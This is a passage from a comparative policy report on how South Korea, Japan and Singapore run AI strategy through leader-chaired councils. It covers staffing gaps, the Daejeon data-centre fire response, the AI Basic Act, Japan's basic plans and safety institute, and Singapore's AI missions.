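### Four months without a vice-chair

The council lost its manager in spring 2026, when two officials left to run for the governing party in the parliamentary by-elections of 3 June. Lee's AI secretary, Ha Jung-woo, left the presidential office on 29 April, and Lim Moon-young, the council's standing vice-chair, left on 6 May. Lim won a seat. Both posts were still empty on 6 August, when the trade newspaper Electronic Times reported difficulties with policy and overseas projects. *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026) described people in the industry as worried that the search for successors had stalled. Lee nominated Ha as vice-chair on 30 August.

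In the meantime, the science ministry did much of the work of coordinating ministries, according to 장 (2026) in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. This is awkward when ministries disagree over money or responsibilities, because the science ministry is often one of the parties. 장 does not name a dispute that stayed unresolved, so the damage is hard to measure.

The gap may have affected one of the council's own tasks. The action plan gave the council until the end of June to propose how the government's chief officers for technology, AI and data should divide their work. Other ministries then had until the end of September to plan the reorganisation. The council's deadline passed while nobody was running it from day to day. In September the council listed its achievements at an anniversary event, and no such proposal appears in Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's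 direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*, though that doesn't prove the council missed the deadline.

Industrial projects seem to have suffered less from the vacancy. While the post was empty, Lee promoted three "mega-projects" in chips, robotics and data centres, and the science ministry began work on a national AI computing centre. A president can push a few favourite projects without a vice-chair, but most safety rules would need someone working every day to settle dozens of smaller disagreements between ministries.

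In his inaugural speech on 31 August, Ha promised to actively settle issues between ministries and to check for himself whether the action plan and the mega-projects led to real investment and industrial growth (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*). Investment and growth are countable results, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts an official will concentrate on. Safety was not among the speech's three priorities.

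Lee Hae-min, the new AI secretary, said in October that walls between ministries slow down good policies (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). She was chairing the fifth meeting of the council of ministries' AI officers, which President Lee had created a year earlier to remove such walls. 장 also warned that, under the new arrangement, each decision could pass through more hands than before if the presidential office, the council and the science ministry do not clearly divide their work on AI policy.

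### The data-centre fire

The best evidence of the council's authority is the task Lee gave it after a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries out of a server room, and all 709 government systems in the building went down. Two days later Lee ordered the council to redesign the state's information systems and report back to him. Its task force first met two days after that.

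The danger was already known, because a fire had disabled a large private data centre in 2022 and the government had tightened the safety rules for private operators. Yet in June 2025 almost 70% of the public facilities that ran the most important systems still had no separate battery room, according to the council's own report (국가인공지능전략위원회, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, 2026). In March 2024 one agency in the Daejeon centre had asked for a backup of a top-grade system, and the centre had refused to provide one until the government settled its policy on backups.

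Ha, who was then AI secretary, led the task force together with the head of a software company. By early February it and its working groups had met about 30 times. Its published record shows ministries defending their territory even after a presidential order:

- The intelligence service wanted the National Security Office to decide security policy for cloud computing and the task force to offer only general direction.
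- A member proposed a new digital agency under the prime minister or the science minister. The interior ministry, which runs the data centre, replied that the government should first examine budgets and security standards.
- The task force and the interior ministry disagreed on how quickly agencies must restore a failed system. In February a member called the ministry's limits of 12 hours for essential public services and five days for important administrative systems too slow by the standards of cloud computing.

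The council settled these disputes mostly by compromise. It proposed a joint unit under the science minister, who is also a deputy prime minister, and postponed the larger reorganisation. Its recovery targets became ranges, 3 to 12 hours and one to five days, with the interior ministry's figures as the upper limits. The president's order forced the ministries to agree on a plan, but it did not make the interior ministry accept the faster recovery times that the outside experts wanted.

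| Measure | Deadline or result |
|---|---|
| Restore all 709 systems | Finished on 30 December 2025, after 95 days |
| Stricter battery standards for public data centres | In force since 11 February 2026 |
| Special survey of all 1,474 public facilities | By the end of March 2026 |
| Compulsory recovery drills, at least once a year | From April 2026 |
| Backups for 134 Daejeon systems, at 306 billion won (about $200 million) | During 2026 |
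| Close the Daejeon centre | By 2030 |

A separate disaster headquarters ran the restoration, with 178 billion won from the government's reserve fund, so the council deserves only part of the credit for the first result. The battery standard is the clearest case of follow-through because it is a binding, public rule that the interior ministry put into force less than five months after the fire. There is less evidence of follow-through on the later measures. Money Today's account of the anniversary event does not mention the redesign.

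The redesign also created business for private companies, because the council decided to move sensitive and open data to private clouds and keep only classified data in government and public data centres. Four members of the task force worked for companies with "cloud" in their names, and Ha had come to government from one of those companies, Naver Cloud. The state centre had plainly failed, so this isn't proof of capture, but no member is listed as representing the public that depends on the services.

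This case supports the claim that a leader can make ministries act together on safety, though under favourable conditions. The fire had shown voters the harm neglect could cause, the new duties fell mainly on the state, and companies could expect contracts. A rule requiring AI developers to test their models would put the new duties on companies, and to work it would have to come before any comparable disaster.

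### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the same month it impeached Yoon, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and imposes duties on companies. It also provides for a national AI committee under the president to oversee AI policy. The action plan serves as the law's basic plan for 2026 to 2028. The council can set priorities for ministries, but the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law.

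The strictest safety duties apply to frontier models, meaning systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations that also use the most advanced technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce the risks, and maintain a process for managing them. The computing threshold is the same as in Biden's executive order and ten times the European Union's, so few models reach it.

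Under the Act, companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label content that people could mistake for real. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives or rights, need risk plans, human oversight and records. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists the kinds of foreign companies that must appoint a representative in South Korea, such as those with at least a million daily users there.

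Enforcement is deliberately weak. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". For at least the first year, it is generally deferring both fines and investigations, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or violations of human rights. The duties on frontier models therefore have little force before harm occurs, which is when risk assessment is supposed to find dangers. The ministry also runs a help desk for companies through the Korea Software Industry Association.

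The AI safety institute opened in November 2024, before the Act became law, and the Act makes the science minister responsible for having one. The science ministry leads more than a third of the action plan, enforces the Act and oversees the institute. South Korea avoids this arrangement in nuclear power, where a separate commission regulates safety. If the institute found a serious fault in a Korean model that the science ministry had funded, the ministry would decide what to do next. The president could overrule it, but only by siding against one of the government's main AI projects.

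Companies had practical reasons to ask for more time. The ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for draft rules and published them in September, four and a half months before the law took effect. In a December survey, 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply, and one lawmaker proposed a delay until January 2029. Seungmin Helen Lee argues that the law burdens small companies without legal departments and does little for people harmed by AI. She recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher penalties, instead of a longer deferral. A phased approach answers the companies' complaint better than a general deferral, since a chatbot start-up and a frontier model developer need different amounts of time.

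The council returned to the law at its third plenary, on 6 November 2026. In the 29 months since the current parliament opened, 477 bills had mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. The council approved a framework under which ministries are to amend the Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover and for which the government plans separate legislation, as 김 (2026) explained in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

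The framework could help safety by preventing ministries from writing contradictory rules. It could also slow progress on safety, because a minister who wanted stricter duties on developers would normally have to work through a law that the science ministry enforces. Safety and the prevention of misuse are two of the framework's four fields, and one of its four principles is to respond immediately when AI causes harm. The deferral of fines could end in January 2027.

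### A turn from oversight to growth?

In the best-known criticism of these changes, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min argued that the government moved the focus from oversight to economic growth by adding "strategy" to the council's name. Writing after the ministry published its draft rules in September 2025, he also pointed to the deferral of fines, their low maximum, the high threshold for frontier models and the ministry's decision not to add to the list of high-risk uses. He expected any real oversight to come from the privacy regulator.

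Min is right about the law, but the committee's longer name is weak evidence of a turn toward growth, because Yoon's committee was already pursuing growth under the shorter name. Its first plenary was about making South Korea a top-three AI power, and its third dealt only with computing, start-ups and data. Even the privacy regulator, in which Min placed his hopes, proposed wider use of data at that meeting.

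How the two bodies organised their work is better evidence. Yoon's committee had a subcommittee for safety and trust. By September 2026 Lee's council had ten divisions, and none of those in Money Today's account has safety in its name. Their reported achievements include strategies for manufacturing, humanoid robots and self-driving cars, but also a plan to protect jobs during industrial change and a group of ministries for international AI governance. The council's two special committees or its several task forces may have handled safety, but it was no longer the subject of a main division.

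The government argues that growth and safety go together. At the anniversary event, the council promised to make security a basic principle at every stage of AI development (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*). Officials also present the deferral as a way to let companies adapt. Industry representatives add that clear rules attract investment, and many would have preferred a longer delay. These arguments have some merit. South Korea did pass binding duties on frontier developers, which the United States has not managed to keep, and the government could enforce them more strictly without a new law.

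But the security the council promotes mostly protects systems from attackers and helps Korean companies sell their products. It does much less about models that behave dangerously without being attacked. As in Washington, safety did best where it overlapped with national security. Lee inherited a committee that already promoted the industry, and gave it more ministers, a full-time manager and the power to check on ministries.

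### The four measures

| Body | Plenary | Who presided |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's committee | 15 by 28 April 2020 | Civilian chair |
| Yoon's committee | 26 September 2024 | Yoon |
| Yoon's committee | Second meeting, before 20 February 2025 | – |
| Yoon's committee | 20 February 2025 | Choi, acting president |
| Lee's council | 8 September 2025 | Lee |
| Lee's council | Late February 2026 | Probably Lim, standing vice-chair |
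| Lee's council | 6 November 2026 | Ha, standing vice-chair |

Moon's civilian-chaired committee met more often than either of its successors. Lee's council held three plenaries in its first 14 months, with more than eight months between the last two. Yoon and Lee each opened their committee in person, but Yoon lost his powers within three months, and Lee seems to have left later plenaries to his vice-chair. Having the president as chair may still give weight to work between meetings, as it did after the fire. But the ministers who attended in November met with a vice-chair, an arrangement close to the one Shin blamed for the failure of Moon's committee.

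Follow-through was best where the president had given a direct order. The council also met some of the action plan's early deadlines, including those for the vulnerability roadmap and K-Moonshot, though both were documents. The plan called for a national institute for AI in science by the end of March 2026, but in September the council claimed only to have supported its planning. Money Today did not report how many of the 326 recommendations ministries had completed, although at least 81 were already due. The council has the power to check on ministries, and publishing that number would be an easy way to show that it uses this power.

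South Korea's record supports the critics who say these councils subordinate safety to industrial policy. Industry gets more money, the numerical targets and the president's personal attention, while developers have light duties that the ministry is not yet enforcing. No published case shows the president or the council making an economic ministry accept a safety rule it opposed. In the closest case, the interior ministry accepted stricter rules for its data centres.

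South Korea's committees have been through two changes of governing party. Yoon closed Moon's committee, and Lee rebuilt Yoon's under a new name within about three months of taking office. The safety institute, which had opened weeks before Yoon's impeachment, outlasted his presidency. So did the AI Basic Act, whose duties on frontier models took effect under Lee. Those duties were set in statute, and they required so little of companies that Lee had no strong reason to remove them.

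## Japan: the AI Strategic Headquarters and its expert panel

Japan's parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea's, and put the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, in charge of it. Its title, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies, describes its contents fairly well. The law has no penalties, unlike South Korea's, which has small fines that the science ministry is deferring.

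### A law that relies on cooperation

In its summary of the act, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, gave two reasons for it. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. The act's stated purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It took full effect on 1 September 2025 and works in four steps:

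1. The AI Strategic Headquarters sets the direction. The prime minister heads it, every minister is a member, and it can ask any government body for the cooperation it needs.
2. The government writes a basic plan, which covers everything from research funding to schools.
3. It also issues guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
4. If an AI system harms people's rights or interests, officials can investigate, work out a response, and give companies guidance and advice.

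Businesses have a legal duty to cooperate with these measures. There is no fine for refusing, although criminal law and sector-specific laws still apply. The government is relying on companies wanting to avoid an investigation and the resulting publicity. This may work for large Japanese firms that deal with ministries every week, but it puts less pressure on foreign developers of frontier models, whose cooperation matters most for safety.

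The minister for AI strategy manages the work between meetings. Kimi Onoda, who has held the post since autumn 2025, has six other portfolios, including economic security, space and the promotion of Japanese culture abroad. Japan has no counterpart to South Korea's full-time vice-chair.

The headquarters lacks the large secretariat and planned monthly meetings of the older Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. It met five times in its first ten months, and its AI policy office belongs to the Cabinet Office secretariat that also serves the science council. On 20 November 2025 Onoda met six of the science council's expert members for 22 minutes so that they could hear about the AI work. So the headquarters has taken the lead from the science council on AI while sharing its officials. Takaichi has since promised a stronger organisation with technical staff from outside government.

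### Ten-minute meetings

| Headquarters meeting | Length | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | 20 minutes | How to run the headquarters; preparing the basic plan and guidelines; future topics |
| Second, before 19 December 2025 | – | – |
| 19 December 2025 | 10 minutes | First basic plan; guidelines |
| Fourth, June 2026 | – | Draft of the second basic plan |
| 10 July 2026 | 10 minutes | Second basic plan; interim strategies for AI in particular sectors |

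More than a dozen ministers cannot debate AI safety in a ten-minute meeting. The minutes of the July meeting contain more than 7,000 Japanese characters of statements from 13 ministers and deputies and instructions from Takaichi. A newsreader would need about 20 minutes to read that text aloud, so the ministers probably submitted much of it in writing. In September, December and July, the headquarters approved every proposal exactly as officials had drafted it.

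A ten-minute meeting can still be useful, because officials have to finish a draft and ministries have to settle their disagreements before the prime minister arrives. The headquarters approved its first plan 14 weeks after its first meeting, which is quick for a document that commits every ministry. However, the public record would look the same whether Takaichi's authority settled disputes during the preparation or officials left the disputed points out.

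Officials do much of the coordinating in a separate promotion council, which the headquarters created at its first meeting. The AI minister chairs the council, and its members are senior officials from across the government. Its working-level group met for an hour on 7 April 2026, and the attendance list includes the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator as well as the national security staff and the police. The participation is broad, but governments can run this kind of interministerial committee without a prime minister.

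The finance minister sent a deputy to the headquarters' meetings in September, December and July, and the defence and transport ministers also sent deputies in July. Finland's finance ministers likewise tended to stay away from their council. Most other Japanese ministers came in person, so attendance was better than at Finland's council, though a ten-minute meeting before the working day is easy to attend.

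### Where the discussion takes place

A 16-member expert panel advises the headquarters and prepares the basic plan. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the panel.

| Panel meeting | Length | Members present | Safety institute's head | Stage of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | 100 minutes | 16 | Present | A week after the order to write the first plan |
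| 4 November 2025 | 120 minutes | 16 | Present | First plan in preparation |
| 5 December 2025 | 120 minutes | 11 | Present | Two weeks before the headquarters approved the first plan |
| 9 April 2026 | 120 minutes | 14 | Present | Revision under way |
| Fifth, before 26 June 2026 | – | – | – | Revision under way |
| 26 June 2026 | 120 minutes | 12 | Not listed | Two weeks before the headquarters approved the second plan |

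The expert panel's five meetings with known times lasted nearly ten hours in total, compared with 40 minutes for the headquarters' three timed meetings. Working groups did more of the groundwork. According to a Cabinet Office paper, they met about 18 times between 2 February and 30 March 2026 on subjects such as investment, skills and data, and three of those sessions dealt with strengthening the safety institute.

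Seven of the panel's 16 members work for companies. Sakana AI and ABEJA mainly develop AI, while Sony, NEC and the cloud provider Sakura Internet sell AI systems or the computing power to run them. The other two companies are the advertising group Hakuhodo DY and Cork, an agency for authors. Five of the remaining members are academics and two are lawyers from large firms. The last two are Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute, and Yuko Harayama, the former science council member, who now runs an international centre for AI experts in Tokyo.

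On the expert panel, people from firms that sell AI outnumber those from the safety institute five to one, and nobody represents workers or consumers. This doesn't necessarily mean that industry has captured the panel. Academics such as Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance, have no obvious stake in fast deployment, and the frontier developers whose models worry governments most, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have no seat. The Japanese firms on the panel might also gain from strict tests of foreign models. Still, the panel's composition makes its members likely to treat safety as a condition for selling AI, because most of them deal with it that way in their work.

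Murakami's absence in June was badly timed, because the draft under discussion promised to expand her institute. Three other members were also absent, and the institute could have made its case earlier.

The panel has less access to the prime minister than its predecessor once had. According to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the Cabinet Office's minutes of the earlier AI Strategy Council, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba attended a half-hour meeting with five of the experts on 2 June 2025. All five moved to the new panel, whose attendance lists include the AI minister but not the prime minister. Experts who could raise a worry about a model with the prime minister in person before the act now have to go through the minister, the secretariat and a ten-minute agenda.

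### What the second plan added

The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. Its four parts, on using AI, creating it, making it trustworthy and working alongside it, came from instructions Ishiba gave in September. When ministers described the governance part in December, they mentioned international rule-making, ways of testing whether AI is trustworthy, technology against false information, the security of AI systems and the policing of crimes committed with AI.

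The second plan, which the headquarters approved in July 2026, starts from the spread of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. It describes technical risks, such as failures that spread from one system to another; social risks, such as unclear responsibility and lost jobs; and security risks, such as cyberattacks that an AI conducts by itself. It does not list the risk of people losing control of AI. Seiichiro Murakami, then the internal affairs minister, had raised that danger at the headquarters' first meeting, but no minister mentioned it in a statement in December or July.

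The plan has ten domestic measures on governance and names a lead body for each. These seven bear most directly on safety:

| Measure | Lead |
|---|---|
| Keep revising the AI act and other rules as models improve, and investigate more flexibly under the act | Cabinet Office |
| Collect incidents and test results at the headquarters, and prompt ministries to re-examine their own rules | Cabinet Office |
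| Give the safety institute more staff and better testing facilities, and feed its findings into rules | Cabinet Office |
| Search important government systems for weaknesses with advanced AI, and warn operators of infrastructure | Cabinet Secretariat |
| Prepare for crime and terrorism that involve AI, including chemical, biological and nuclear attacks | National Police Agency |
| Develop ways to detect AI-generated content and to control AI | Internal affairs ministry |
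| Protect young people who use AI | Children and Families Agency |

The first three seem to be the main additions. In December Takaichi had ordered a larger institute, but neither she nor her ministers mentioned revising the act, collecting incidents at the headquarters or feeding test results into rules. The third measure is the most useful on paper, because a finding does little for safety unless it changes a rule. The plan doesn't specify how or how soon that would happen.

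Japan's Cabinet Office leads five of the ten domestic governance measures and, unlike South Korea's science ministry, has no industry of its own to look after. This is an advantage of running AI policy from the centre, whether or not the prime minister attends meetings. The advantage is partial because the same office also leads the strategies for investing in AI in particular sectors.

Officials published the draft of the second plan in June and gave the public less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked for about a month in its *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026). It had also complained that the consultation on the guidelines was too short. If a federation with a policy department found the time too short, a patients' group or a small charity had little chance of responding. Between the June draft and the July text, officials added help for small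 firms and a promise of guidelines on the unauthorised use of people's voices, and they reworded the measure on young people. The other nine domestic governance measures stayed almost word for word the same.

None of the plan's 80 or so measures has a completion date, so outsiders cannot tell when one is late, whereas South Korea's deadlines at least make delays visible. The headquarters is to follow up on the plan, choose and monitor benchmarks, and consult the expert panel. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now. Annual revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it also lets a ministry carry an unfinished measure into the next plan without anyone declaring that it failed.

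### Two hundred people for the safety institute

Takaichi gave the institute its most concrete promise at the headquarters meeting on 19 December 2025. She told her ministers that people were increasingly anxious about AI's safety and that she wanted the institute to grow towards 200 staff, as many as Britain's. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, she told Onoda and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, to bring in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities.

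The best evidence from Japan for leader-chaired councils is that Prime Minister Takaichi gave an industry minister a safety task with a numerical target in front of the whole cabinet. It is less clear that the industry ministry had to give anything up. The AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the ministry oversees, so more staff for the institute also means more staff within the ministry's reach. After the Fukushima accident, by contrast, Japan moved nuclear safety out of the same ministry. The idea also did not come only from the prime minister. On the same day, a subcommittee of her Liberal Democratic Party published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute that also took the British institute as its model.

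The party wanted developers around the world to hire the institute to test frontier models before release. At first the institute would rely on other public agencies and private organisations for the technical work, and later it would do the tests itself. Participation would be voluntary, as in the United States. Japan would be asking for access that the United States and Britain also want, with a smaller market to offer in return, so the institute would have to attract developers with its skill, and the staffing target matters for that reason as well as for prestige.

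In July 2026 Takaichi again promised to strengthen the institute but gave no number. The second plan mentions more staff but not the figure of 200. Neither the plan nor the ministers' statements gave the institute's current headcount or budget, so nobody outside government can tell whether it has grown since the order. Takaichi was the only speaker in the December and July minutes who mentioned the institute by name. Akazawa, one of the two ministers responsible, talked both times about domestic AI models, industrial data and robots.

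### A new prime minister within six weeks

Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister in October 2025, less than six weeks after the headquarters first met, and Onoda took over AI strategy from Minoru Kiuchi. Both Takaichi and Ishiba belong to the Liberal Democratic Party.

Most of the arrangements stayed the same. The panel kept the same 16 members, and the same two officials still ran the secretariat. The second edition kept the four parts of Ishiba's plan and the ambition to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Kiuchi had told the first meeting that the government would review the plan at least once a year, and Onoda's ministry officials did so after seven months. Several ministers changed jobs but stayed in the cabinet. Kiuchi returned to the headquarters in December as minister for growth strategy.

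Safety and promotion both gained emphasis under Takaichi, which doesn't fit well with the expectations of either side in the debate over these councils. Ishiba's instructions at the first meeting covered research into harms, guidelines and international rules, but did not mention the safety institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. In December, Takaichi devoted the second of her seven instructions to the institute. She also tied AI much more closely to national power, with more than ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) for AI policies and new tax breaks for investment. Advances in AI may explain part of the change. By July, several ministers were talking about advanced models that could carry out cyberattacks, a danger that Ishiba's cabinet had less reason to discuss in September 2025.

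The handover was an easy test because the act gives the headquarters a legal basis and the governing party stayed the same. Japan's experience does not yet show what a successor from the opposition would do.

### The four measures

Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters has met regularly but briefly. It met in both its first and second calendar years, and Ishiba or Takaichi chaired all three timed meetings, a better record than South Korea's president seems to have had after the launch. The prime ministers' recorded time totals 40 minutes. Meetings this short leave time to announce priorities and assign tasks, but not to work through a dispute over whether to delay a model.

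Takaichi's December instructions make follow-through possible to check, since many of them had a measurable result.

| Instruction in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai, the government's AI service, from May | 180,000 officials, according to the second plan |
| Revise the basic plan by summer, with an investment roadmap | Approved on 10 July |
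| Build a Japanese general-purpose model for robots | Development to begin in summer |
| Hold an international AI summit in Japan as soon as possible | No date; Takaichi repeated the instruction |
| Expand the safety institute towards 200 staff | No headcount; a new promise to expand it |

The government reported how many people use Gennai but not how many work at the institute, although employees are easier to count than users of a computer service. The institute may still have been hiring successfully. Officials also met their deadline for the plan, but writing a plan is the easiest kind of follow-through, and the act's binding provisions mostly require the government to produce such documents.

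Safety has a larger place in Japan's plan than in the parts of South Korea's that cover computing and new technology, and the Cabinet Office leads much of the safety work. The investment forecasts and numerical targets, however, are for industry. The second plan forecasts public and private investment up to 2040 of ¥23.1 trillion for AI in particular sectors, ¥10.5 trillion for robots and other physical AI, and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors. Akazawa announced a target of about 10 million robots by 2040. Five of the 13 ministers and deputies with statements in the July minutes mentioned a harm that AI could cause, mostly cyberattacks, crime or danger to children, and none of the 13 proposed a duty on developers.

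One bill suggests how Japan may try to reconcile the two goals. Under the plan, the privacy regulator is to prepare for a change in the law that would let companies share personal data for AI development without each person's consent, if they use it only for purposes like statistics. The same bill would introduce financial penalties for companies that break these conditions, whereas the AI act has no such penalties. The plan lists the bill among its measures to increase the use of AI, so the safeguard comes as a condition of a concession to industry.

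The review of the AI act could matter more. Takaichi wants the government to be able to evaluate advanced models, which might require a power to demand access to them. But in the same sentence of her July instructions, she called for a thorough overhaul of regulations to suit AI. A newly reorganised council on AI and digital reform is to work on that overhaul with the headquarters and the government's deregulation council, so officials who want fewer rules will help decide whether developers must give the government access to their models.

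The headquarters, the panel and the plan outlasted the prime minister who launched them, and the safety institute was promised more after the change in leadership than it had been before. That promise rests on an instruction from Takaichi. A successor could not cancel the act simply by changing the agenda, but the act does not set the institute's size or give it any power over developers.

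## Singapore: a prime minister's council built around economic missions

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong set up Singapore's National AI Council in February 2026, apparently without a dedicated law. The council consists of seven ministers, including Wong, and works mainly on a set of economic projects called AI Missions. Most safety work happens under the digital ministry rather than the council. The council is too new to judge, but Wong also chairs an older research council with a 20-year record, which he took over from his predecessor.

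### Seven ministers and four sectors

The missions cover advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, and the council members' portfolios largely match them. According to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026), Wong's six colleagues include Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and trade minister, who also chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. Health minister Ong Ye Kung and acting transport minister Jeffrey Siow cover healthcare and connectivity. The others are Josephine Teo (digital development), Tan See Leng (manpower) and Chee Hong Tat (national development).

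The council's list of members did not include the ministers for home affairs, defence or foreign affairs. In a cyberattack on hospitals, the health and digital ministers would know each other from the council, but the home affairs minister, who oversees the police, would not have been at its meetings.

Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) gives the council three functions: to set the direction of the national AI strategy and oversee the missions, to commission missions in sectors with "strong industry relevance and growth potential", and to "unlock regulations and resources" so that companies can develop and deploy AI faster. Safety is not among them, and none requires the council to slow a project down. Regulation comes up only as something to adjust for the sake of speed. The adjustments can still include safeguards. Wong told parliament that companies would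 test safely in sandboxes, where they try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

This fits the government's economic strategy. Singapore doesn't expect to build the largest models and wants to be where companies deploy AI, in sectors that produced around 40% of its GDP in 2025. The government's May 2026 update of its AI strategy proposes using AI for automated air traffic management and to support doctors' decisions, where failures could hurt people.

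### What has come out of the council so far

The government does not appear to have published the date, agenda or minutes of any council meeting. The council may have met often, but outsiders can follow its work only through individual ministers' announcements.

On 20 May, Teo presented the strategy update and outlined the four missions. The Straits Times' *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector* reported that the tasks under consideration included moving passengers and baggage between terminals and sequencing aircraft for landing and take-off. Gan announced the details for finance on 18 November. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) lists three missions: preventing financial crime, improving access to financing, and making transactions by AI agents safe. Gan also faced a more urgent AI issue that day,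 because new American rules required licences for exporting advanced chips to Singapore.

The mission on AI agents is the part of the council's programme closest to AI safety. An agent that pays the wrong person, or that a fraudster takes over, could empty an account, and banks will hesitate to let agents make payments until someone solves these problems. Safety work therefore speeds up adoption, which is the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It is much less likely to do so where the victims are not customers, as when a model helps someone attack a foreign power grid.

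Neither announcement shows whether the council changed anything. Without the council, Gan could still have launched finance missions as chairman of MAS, and Teo could still have updated the 2023 strategy. No published case shows the council settling a disagreement between two agencies.

### Where the safety work is done

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which belongs to Teo's ministry and regulates telecoms and media, does much of the work on AI governance. In January 2026, weeks before Wong announced the council, it issued a framework for AI agents, which the government calls the first of its kind from any government. The framework asks organisations to do four things:

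- assess an agent's risks in advance and limit what it can do
- make particular people accountable for it
- build in technical controls
- help users to use it responsibly

Compliance is voluntary. In a reply to a member of parliament, the ministry (MDDI) said that the controls should match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

Testing is voluntary as well. A foundation that the government launched in 2023 runs a sandbox in which independent firms test companies' AI applications for risks. By May 2026 the sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors. The applications are products built on AI models, such as a bank's chatbot, so testing them provides little evidence about the dangers of the underlying frontier models.

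Research on the models themselves falls to the AI safety institute, a role the government gave in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre has since worked on joint tests with other countries' institutes. The strategy update mentions it only in the chapter on data, for its research on sharing data privately. Singapore has probably influenced frontier safety more by hosting meetings than through the institute. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, and it held a second meeting in May 2026.

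Binding rules may follow. In March, Teo promised to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, 2026). In the May update, the government committed to assessing whether it needs a general AI law. Teo raised the idea of safety regulation in September, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was still studying the matter.

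Wong has gone further on AI safety internationally than at home. On 12 October he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). On 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, he proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Singapore has no independent AI auditor of its own. Neither proposal appears to have been a decision of his council.

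### The links between the two

Neither the IMDA nor the safety institute appears to have a formal channel to the council, such as a duty to report test results to it or a right to a reply. Their connection to the council is through Teo, who sits on it and is responsible for the IMDA. If the IMDA thought a mission was unsafe, she would have to raise the concern with colleagues whose sectors the missions are meant to transform.

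The strategy update's ten priorities, one of which concerns trust and safety, are supposed to "better support" the council's ambitions. On that description, safety work serves the missions and has no authority over them. An official review of economic strategy in June gave safety a similar role. Xinhua's *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions* (2026) reports that the review recommended attracting AI projects with data, computing power and sandboxes while strengthening governance and safety.

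Safety research is also linked to the prime minister indirectly, through its funding. The National Research Foundation, a department of his office, helped pay for the Digital Trust Centre. It also supports a plan to spend more than S$1 billion (about US$780 million) on public AI research and training between 2025 and 2030, with "responsible AI" among the priorities. The foundation is the secretariat of the older research council, so safety research has a route to a council that Wong chairs, though not to the one where ministers discuss the missions.

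### The research council and its five-year plans

Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, started the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council in 2006. Ministers sit on it with scientists and business leaders, some of them from abroad. It seems to meet about once a year, and the government publishes its main decisions but no minutes. Its influence is most visible in the five-year research budgets.

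| Years | Public research budget (S$ billion) | Prime minister when announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 13.6 | Lee |
| 2011–2015 | 16.1 | Lee |
| 2016–2020 | 19 | Lee |
| 2021–2025 | 25, later raised to 28 | Lee |
| 2026–2030 | 37 | Wong |

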